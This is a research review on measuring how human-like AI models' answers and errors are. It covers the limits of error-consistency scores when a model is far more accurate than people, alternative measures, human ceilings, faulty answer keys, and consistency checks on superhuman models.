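If a person answers 70% of questions correctly, the highest Cohen's kappa a model can reach with that person, comparing which questions each gets right or wrong, is 1 when the model is also 70% accurate, 0.74 at 80%, 0.41 at 90% and 0.05 at 99%. In Tufino and colleagues' physics test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% and the students averaged 62%. A model as accurate as Gemini could reach at most 0.10 with an average student, even if the student also missed every question the model missed.

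Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann described error consistency as separate from accuracy and published limits on it. But their limits depend only on expected agreement, so they don't show how a gap in accuracy lowers the highest possible score. Two answerers who are each right 80% of the time have an expected agreement of 0.68 and could score 1. A person who is right 70% of the time and a model that is right 95% of the time have the same expected agreement but can score no more than 0.22.

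Klein and colleagues offer a more intuitive way to read the score. Imagine a model that copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a random share $c$ of the items and answers independently on the rest. If the two have the same accuracy, $\kappa$ equals $c$. Otherwise,

$$\kappa = c \cdot \frac{1 - p_h^2 - (1-p_h)^2}{1 - e}.$$

For the 95% model that shares all its errors with the person, the fraction is 0.42/0.32, or about 1.31, so $c$ is about 0.17. We would expect the same score from a model that copied the person on one item in six and was right on all the others. The score is low because the model makes few errors, even though the person makes all of those errors too.

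Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right half the time. The fraction is then 1 for every model, and $\kappa$ equals the share copied. This makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't remove the limit. A model that is right 95% of the time can score at most 0.10 against a person who is right half the time, because copying more of the person's results would push its error rate above 5%.

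### Dividing by the highest possible score

An obvious fix is to divide $\kappa$ by its maximum. The 95% model that errs only where the person errs then scores 0.22/0.22 = 1, and the one that errs only where the person is right scores −0.43. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (Safak, 2020) also derives the lowest value $\kappa$ can take for given accuracies. Dividing negative scores by the size of that minimum changes the second model's $\kappa$ from −0.09 to −1.

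The repaired score no longer penalises a model for making fewer errors than people, as long as it makes some. For a perfect model, the maximum is 0, so the repaired score is 0/0, which is undefined. An undefined score is arguably better than a score of 0, which would suggest that the model is unlike people when there is no evidence either way.

When a model is almost perfect, the repaired score can be calculated but means little. A model that is right on 99 items out of 100 gets a perfect 1 if its only error falls on one of the 30 items that the person misses, which has a 30% chance of happening by luck. A model with five errors also gets 1 if they all fall on those 30 items, but the chance of that happening by luck is only about 1 in 530, so its score is far better evidence that it resembles the person. Reports of a repaired score should therefore include the number of errors the model made.

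### Log-likelihood

Some tests score a model by the probability it gave to each person's answer. Binz and colleagues used this kind of score to compare base and post-trained models on Psych-201. If the model gave the person's answer probability $q$, its loss on that answer is $-\ln q$, measured in *nats*, and lower is better.

Take an item with two options that 30% of people get wrong. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of

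$$-(0.7 \ln 0.99 + 0.3 \ln 0.01) = 1.39 \text{ nats}.$$

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, matching the split among people, has an average loss of 0.61 nats, the lowest possible on this item because nobody can predict which people will get it wrong. A model that doesn't know the answer and gives each option 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, so on this score it is much more human-like than the model that knows the answer.

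Nearly all of the knowledgeable model's loss comes from the 30% of people who are wrong, and this loss grows as the model becomes more certain. Each tenfold cut in the probability it gives the wrong answer, from 0.01 to 0.001 for example, adds about 0.69 nats. If that probability is zero, the loss is infinite. Log-likelihood therefore penalizes a perfect model more heavily than error consistency does.

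But log-likelihood rewards accurate forecasts of people's answers, not mistakes as such. On the same item, a model that is 99% sure of the *wrong* answer loses 3.23 nats, because most people are right. The informed model could lose only 0.61 nats if the researcher scored its forecast of people's answers instead of its own answer.

### Whether the wrong answers match

If a person answers that the ball keeps curving and a model answers that it rolls back into the tube, error consistency counts this as agreement because both are wrong. A model's score can therefore rise because of an error that no person would make.

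Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, propose *misclassification agreement* to separate such cases. They compare it to a multiple-choice exam: if two students keep choosing the same wrong options, they may share a misunderstanding, or the question may be misleading. The measure uses only the items that both answerers get wrong. If $\tilde{o}$ is the share of those items on which they give the same wrong answer, and $\tilde{e}$ is the share expected by chance, then

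$$\text{MA} = \frac{\tilde{o} - \tilde{e}}{1 - \tilde{e}}.$$

Misclassification agreement is closer than error consistency to what we need to study misconceptions, because a misconception leads to a particular wrong answer. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found that the two measures often give different results. On badly distorted images, many pairs of answerers had high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, meaning that they failed on the same images but gave different wrong answers.

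But an accurate model leaves few items to compare. If the 95% model errs only where the person errs, they both miss just five items. If they would match by chance on a quarter of such items, four matches out of five give a score of 0.73 and three give 0.47, so one answer changes the score by more than a quarter of a point. If the model's errors are unrelated to the person's, they will both miss only one or two items on average. A perfect model has no errors to compare and therefore no score. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues warn that measures based on errors may be unreliable when the answerers are nearly perfect.

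They also propose a measure that doesn't require the model and people to get the same items wrong. For each type of item, it compares the wrong answers the model tends to give with those people tend to give. A model that often mistakes bears for dogs would count as similar to people who make the same mistake on other pictures of bears. This measure uses more of the data, but it still can't describe a model that makes no errors. The formula adds a small artificial count to every possible answer to avoid zeros, so for a perfect model it compares people's mistakes with an even spread of mistakes the model never made.

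### The human ceiling

People don't agree perfectly with one another, so it would be unfair to expect a model to agree perfectly with them. Researchers often measure how well people agree with each other and treat that as the *human ceiling*, the highest score a human-like model can be expected to reach. They can then report a model's score as a share of that ceiling.

Calling the rate of agreement between people a "ceiling" is misleading, because models can score above it. Suppose that 70% of people answer each item in a two-option test correctly, and that their errors are independent. Two people then give the same answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A perfect model agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, 12 points above the ceiling, even though it makes none of their errors.

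A model can also exceed the ceiling on error consistency, though only if it makes some errors. If two people each miss 30 items out of 100, and 15 of those are the same, their error consistency with each other is 0.29. A model that misses only the 15 shared items has an error consistency of 0.58 with each of them. It is more accurate than both people and agrees with each of them more than they agree with each other, because it makes their shared mistakes but not their individual ones.

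*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest error consistency with people that any set of answers could reach on a standard set of image tests. The maximum is 0.674, while people averaged 0.43 with one another. The answers that reach this maximum would be right 67% of the time, slightly less often than the people were (72%). As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible score falls to 0.

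Dividing by the human ceiling doesn't correct for a model's accuracy. If the ceiling is 0.49, the model with 95% accuracy that shares all its errors with the person scores 0.22/0.49 = 0.45. The model therefore appears less than half as human-like as a person, although every mistake it makes is also a human mistake.

### How the scores worked in vision research

Most of the evidence on error consistency comes from object recognition tests in which people see an image for a fifth of a second and choose among 16 categories, such as bear and chair. Errors on these tests are mostly failures to see what is in the picture rather than false beliefs. But error consistency is calculated the same way for both, so the studies still show how the scores behave with real data.

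Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with the image-recognition networks of the time. One test used pictures with conflicting cues, such as the shape of one object and the texture of another. People's average error consistency with one another was 0.33. A standard network called ResNet-50 scored 0.07 with people, as did CORnet-S, which its developers had presented as the best current model of the part of the primate visual system that recognizes objects. The two networks scored 0.71 with each other. The networks were generally less accurate than people in these tests, so their low scores with people weren't the result of outperforming them.

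In 2021, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 85,120 responses from 90 people with those of 52 models on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images. More accurate models made more human-like errors on the five sets where people still outperformed models, but not on the 12 where models had overtaken people.

The formula for the maximum may explain part of this contrast. When people are right 70% of the time, the highest possible score rises from 0.60 to 1 as a model's accuracy improves from 50% to 70%, then falls to 0.41 as its accuracy improves to 90%. A model that improves in the same way throughout could therefore seem to approach people and then stop. The formula can't be the full explanation, because a higher maximum allows a higher score but doesn't produce one.

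Klein and colleagues reanalysed the same data to see how precise the scores were. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the models. But the models' confidence intervals were so wide that each overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between models could be due to chance. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per answerer, with accuracy of about 75% and no more than 90%. Tests of misconceptions are usually far smaller. Tufino and colleagues used 21 questions, for example, and Yeltekin and Bauer used 60.

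### Making a model more human by blurring its view

Wolff and colleagues raised the error consistency of OpenCLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, by blurring each input image.

| | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, normal images | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 72% |

The blur closed more than half of the gap between the model and people, but also lowered the model's accuracy to the human level. The researchers think the blur works because the human visual system loses similar fine detail when an image appears only briefly. That is plausible, and removing coarse features instead of fine ones gave low scores. But this also cut accuracy drastically, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from human-like blur and how much from matching people's accuracy.

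Wolff and colleagues suspect that the conflict between accuracy and human-likeness isn't only a product of the formula. They argue that a machine more accurate than people must use features that people don't, so its behaviour should generally differ from theirs. This is too strong as a general rule. The model that misses only the 15 items that both people miss is more accurate than either of them, and it could achieve this just by making fewer careless mistakes. A model could also avoid a person's error about the curved tube by applying a law of motion that the person knows but didn't think to use.

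### Models that are both more accurate and more human

Athreya and Malladi tested 45 newer models on 80 black silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier study. The people were right 71.9% of the time on average, and their mean error consistency with one another, the human ceiling, was 0.489. Of the models, 34 were more accurate than the people. Four of these, all closed commercial models, also reached the ceiling, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 had a median score of 78% of the ceiling.

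Overall, the more accurate models tended to make somewhat more human-like errors, despite the paper's title, but the relationship was loose (the rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was 0.38). For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and SigLIP, an open model, were both more accurate than people, but the correlation between which images were hard for the model and which were hard for people was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 0.53 for SigLIP.

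Athreya and Malladi argue that these differences aren't a side effect of the measure, because accuracy and error consistency can vary independently. The two can do so only within limits. People were right on 71.9% of the silhouettes, so a model that is right on more than about 89% can't reach an error consistency of 0.489, whatever errors it makes. The strongest models scored between 0.54 and 0.59, which is possible only with an accuracy below about 88%. If their accuracy rises much further, their error consistency will have to fall.

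The ceiling also varies widely between people. Error consistency ranged from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs of people, and the most typical person scored 0.616 against the average of the other nine. The leading models were therefore about as close to the group as its most typical members, though with only 80 images their exact order is uncertain.

### How difficulty changes the ranking

The choice of items can also change which model looks most human. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distorted images by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy, which let them compare blur, noise and low contrast at equal levels of human difficulty. They found four levels, from images that people recognise about as easily as undistorted ones to images on which people can only guess.

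On the easiest images, models were usually more accurate than people, and there were too few errors for misclassification agreement to be very informative. On the hardest images, people agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, so there was no shared human pattern for a model to match. Xu, Dickens and colleagues therefore ranked the models only on the two middle difficulty levels, using the average of error consistency and misclassification agreement as a share of the human ceiling.

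Models trained on both images and language did well at both levels of difficulty. Among models trained only on images, convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small patches, were more human-like than vision transformers on moderately difficult images but less human-like on harder ones. Mixing all the images together would have hidden this reversal, and testing at only one level could have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

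No model in this study came close to the human ceiling, while four did in Athreya and Malladi's. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Xu, Dickens and colleagues tested older models, such as VGG and CLIP, on many kinds of distortion, and also considered which wrong answer a model gave. Athreya and Malladi's four leaders were recent commercial models, and they reached the ceiling on silhouettes alone, with a score that ignores whether a model and a person give the same wrong answer when both misidentify a bear.

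## How to credit knowledge beyond human ability without hiding divergence

A model that answers "straight" to the ball problem does better than the people who draw a curve, but correcting folk physics doesn't take it beyond what people already know. Newton's laws are more than three hundred years old, and any physics teacher can explain why the ball stops curving at the mouth of the tube.

Going beyond most experts is harder. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields as far apart as fluid flow, electronic structure and cosmology. A world expert could typically solve a problem from their own field in about a day. But the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50, so a model that solves nearly all of them has a wider range than any single expert. It hasn't gone beyond experts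 as a group, because the specialists who contributed the problems also supplied the solutions.

At the third level, nobody has the answer. Chandra and colleagues mention several open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A result stays at this level only until people learn it. Once specialists have read the proof, another model that gives the same answer still surpasses most experts, but not all of them.

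Researchers can compare a model with different things at each of the three levels. For the curved tube, they have a reliable answer and a record of what people draw. For a research problem, they have an answer that one specialist worked out and few others can check. For an open problem, they have no known answer and no settled human belief, so they can't set a descriptive target.

### A one-sided measure of similarity

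The simplest way to avoid penalising a model for extra knowledge is to leave that knowledge out of the score. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gives a formula that allows this. It treats two things as sets of features and compares what they share with what each has alone. If the features are beliefs, then

$$S = \frac{\text{shared}}{\text{shared} + a \times \text{human-only} + b \times \text{model-only}}.$$

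The weights $a$ and $b$ don't have to be equal, because Tversky argues that similarity can depend on direction. For example, we say that a portrait resembles a person, not that the person resembles the portrait. If both weights are 1, the score is the *symmetric overlap*, the number of shared beliefs divided by the number that either side holds. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, the score is the share of human beliefs that the model also holds, and the model's other beliefs don't affect it.

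Suppose people hold 100 beliefs, of which 20 are false. A model shares the 80 true ones, corrects the 20 false ones and adds 400 on matters about which people have no opinion. It therefore has 420 beliefs that people lack (the 20 corrections and the 400 additions).

- The symmetric overlap is 80/(80 + 20 + 420) = 0.15.
- The share of human beliefs captured is 80/(80 + 20) = 0.80.
- The share of *true* human beliefs captured is 80/80 = 1.00.

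The symmetric overlap is clearly unsuitable. A model that held only the 80 shared truths would score 0.80. Learning the 20 corrections would lower its score to 0.67, and then learning the other 400 things would lower it to 0.15. The third score avoids this problem because it doesn't penalize a model for correcting people or knowing more than they do.

If 100 of the 400 additions are false, all three scores stay the same. The model could believe anything about matters on which people have no opinion and still get 1.00 on the third, one-sided score, so that score hides divergence. A small $b$ doesn't solve this. With $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.1, the model scores 80/(80 + 20 + 42) = 0.56 whether or not the 100 additions are false, because the formula compares the model only with people, not with the facts.

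Comparisons between models and brains have a similar weakness. Researchers usually show the same images to a model and an animal, and test how well the model's internal activity predicts the animal's neurons. This one-way mapping works like a score with $b$ = 0, because parts of the model that match nothing in the brain don't count against it. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) also mapped in the other direction, from neurons in a macaque's visual cortex to a model's units, and found a group of units with no match. Mappings between two monkeys worked equally well both ways, so the mismatch isn't simply a result of recording from too few neurons. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) recommends mapping in both directions, using only the kinds of function needed to map one real animal's brain to another's. In *Bidirectional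 Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026), training increased the share of a vision model's activity that neurons could predict, from 12% to 29%, but made prediction in the usual direction somewhat worse. A two-way mapping shows how much of a model has no match in the brain, but not whether that part is useful knowledge or a quirk.

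### Five counts in place of one score

A scorecard can keep apart what a single score combines. For a fixed list of questions, researchers record whether each of the model's answers is true and whether people give the same answer. This is how three models would look in the invented case:

| | All 400 additions true | 100 additions false | Exact copy of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared truths | 80 | 80 | 80 |
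| Shared errors | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Corrected errors | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| New truths | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Errors no person makes | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The first two models had identical overlap scores but now look different. If a model lacked some of the true things people know, its count of shared truths would fall below 80. If it replaced a human error with a different error, that answer would go in the last row.

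On the descriptive view, a model gains credit for the truths and errors it shares with the people it is compared with, and loses credit for correcting their errors. Knowing truths they don't know is irrelevant at best, and it is a fault when a model simulating a pupil knows research physics. On the normative view, a model gains credit for shared truths, corrected errors and new truths, and loses credit for any error, whether or not people share it.

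Supporters of the third view would score the model's own answers as the normative view does. They would also need the forecast score, because the correct model and the informed model have the same five counts.

An error that no person makes counts against a model on all three views, although error consistency can treat it as agreement.

However, researchers can't easily establish that "no person" makes an error. If none of 60 people gives a particular answer, as many as 5% of the population might still give it (at the 95% confidence level). A careful researcher would describe the last row as errors that are rare among people and report the sample size.

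The counts also depend on how the researcher divides up knowledge. "A ball leaves a curved tube in a straight line" could count as one belief or a hundred, one for each shape of tube. Tversky similarly points out that any list of features comes from an earlier selection. The number 400 therefore means little by itself, but researchers can compare two models fairly on the same list.

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

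Filling in the scorecard requires a way to tell new truths from new errors. Chandra and colleagues could check answers against their contributors' solutions. They rewrote each problem to have a numerical answer that would be hard to guess. They then tested five *agents*, language models that can use tools such as a programming environment, running each once with web search and once without.

| | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without |
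|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Losing web access made little difference, although many of the problems depend on formulas from published papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. So these models surpass most experts partly because they have memorised what other experts wrote.

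Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they rechecked those answers with the contributors, they found subtle errors in the contributors' solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case. Answers that had looked like errors no person makes were correct answers that the experts had missed.

This test is not the only one with a faulty answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the official answers to 99 physics questions it reviewed from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard questions for AI systems, were unphysical or incorrect.

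As models improve, their disagreements with an answer key become stronger evidence that the key is wrong. Suppose that 16% of a key's answers are wrong and that a model is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the key. The key alone is wrong on 0.16 × 0.95 = 15.2% of questions, the model alone on 0.84 × 0.05 = 4.2%, and both on 0.8%. When the two differ, the model is right about three times in four. A model that is wrong 40% of the time would be right in about one disagreement in five. A researcher who treats every disagreement as the model's error will therefore make more mistakes with a strong model than with a weak one.

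Rechecking only the disagreements misses any mistake that a contributor and an agent share. Their answers match, so nobody looks again, and the scorecard records the mistake as a shared truth. An agent that learned its methods from the contributor's published papers might well make the same mistake.

Chandra and colleagues note that the weaker agents also made errors an expert would have spotted at once. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, but Gemini and GLM both used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. People might still make an error that is obvious to an expert, since a student new to the field might copy the same formulas.

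### Checking answers that nobody has

When there is no human solution to consult, the most reliable alternative is formal proof checking in mathematics. A program such as Lean checks each line of a formal proof against fixed rules, so nobody has to know in advance whether the theorem is true. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent examples: formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem and a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask. For example, a theorem about balls in tubes would be of little use if the formal definition of a tube left out the wall.

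Experiments can check claims about the physical world. If a model predicts where a ball will go after it leaves an oddly shaped channel, a researcher can build the channel and roll a ball through it. A correct prediction doesn't prove the reasoning behind it is right, though. The impetus theory and Newton's laws both predict that a ball leaving a *straight* tube will go straight. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark for reproducing and extending work in theoretical physics, similarly warns that a matching number doesn't by itself make an analytical argument valid.

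Experiments can also be too slow or too coarse. Forecasts can't be scored until the events have happened. Playing games against a chess engine shows that it is stronger than people, but not which of its moves were mistakes. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose testing whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the group-stage forecast is lower, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and we know this before any match is played.

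In general, a researcher looks for questions $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ with a known relation $P$ that forces a relation $Q$ between their true answers. A model $f$ is consistent if

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q\big(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots\big)$$

for all such questions. One violation proves that the model has made a mistake, but it doesn't reveal which answer is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself. Leela evaluates a position on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and castling isn't possible, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so the evaluation should stay the same. It should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move, and should hardly change after the best move.

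| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping White's and Black's situations | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

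The first row isn't quite comparable with the others, because the researchers generated its positions artificially and took the largest change among several versions of each. Large changes were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, and then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

These results also show how large some of the mistakes must be. If two positions have the same true value and Leela's evaluations of them differ by 0.5, at least one evaluation is off by 0.25 or more. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on ordinary positions doesn't mean failures are hard to find.

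Language models failed similar tests. GPT-4 sometimes predicted a worse sporting record for a later year than for an earlier one, although a record can only stand or improve. GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's criminal record. Both models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on how good a model is.

In the invented case, consistency tests could give a minimum for the number of false additions. If researchers found 30 separate pairs of contradictory beliefs among the 400, at least 30 of the additions must be false. The tests can't give a maximum, because false beliefs can be consistent. In the folk model, the ball curves however we turn the picture of the tube, so the model passes every test of that kind.

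People are inconsistent too. Someone who thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller fails a test with the same logic as the one about Argentina. A failed consistency test shows that a model has made an error, but researchers need human data to find out whether people make the same error.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* later applied the idea to whole world models in games, logic puzzles and navigation, where fixed rules determine what can happen next. Its measures draw on a theorem implying that two histories lead to the same situation exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. For example, if two routes through a city end at the same corner facing the same way, a model should allow the same next turns after either route. The models did well on existing tests for a world model, but the paper's measures showed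 that their world models were much less coherent than they appeared.

### Failures that people don't expect

Exams work for people partly because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *keystone* for a minimal set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only by understanding the concept. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, it can answer every keystone question correctly without understanding the concept.

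The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, a model still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one. It was also wrong on a little over a quarter of yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example, where guessing would be wrong half the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme and then recognised that they didn't.

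Some people might fail in these ways too. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it. That is reasonable for rhyme, but many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably miss some examples of it. People's descriptions can also conflict with their actions, but in the pendulum experiment their errors were mostly in the descriptions, whereas the models defined concepts correctly and then misused them.

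More recent models still fail at some easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam to measure how reliably models do things that most people find simple. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, and the researchers gave it to 18 models.

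The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and could solve every group when given several attempts. But they averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants. The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 percentage points lower on being right every time than on being right at least once.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time and sixteen in a row about 61%. People also miscount mugs occasionally, so a rule that allows no mistakes would lower their results too. A fair comparison has to apply the same rule to models and people.

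The results probably also exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions. The researchers built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, and kept only questions on which a failure would seem absurd. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. Most of these failures may therefore come from misreading the picture, as in the relative-motion test, rather than from false beliefs about the world.

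Because models are unreliable, the scorecard needs more than one attempt per question. A model might answer a question with a shared truth on the first attempt and a strange error on the second. Researchers could report how often its answers to each question fall into each row.

Strange errors cause particular trouble because people use a model's successes to predict where else it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that one model can do strictly more than another and still perform worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a person who has tried it uses it only for that. Its answers are then always right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is normally easier. Someone who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it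 with all three, and if they use it equally for each, it is wrong a third of the time.

MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) describes a study that collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change their estimate. The study found that participants were good at predicting how other people would do on a related question but much worse at predicting how models would do.

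The researchers then trained a small language model to imitate these judgements and compared its expectations with the performance of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, these expectations fitted GPT-4 best (a score of 0.569 out of 1). But when each wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, which suits a user who relies on a model only if they are 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

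With weights that extreme, the score almost entirely measures how doubtful people were about the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people gave it, on average, about a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. This is good evidence that people trusted every model too much on the questions it would fail, but a one-percentage-point difference in a sample of 500 question pairs is weak evidence that they trusted the stronger model more.

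The survey is from 2024, and Rambachan suggested then that people might get better at this as they used language models more. Seeing failures may help more than seeing successes. The imitation model predicted that people would change their expectations 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. Someone who has watched a model solve a research problem in physics might therefore judge it more accurately after also watching it miscount the mugs.
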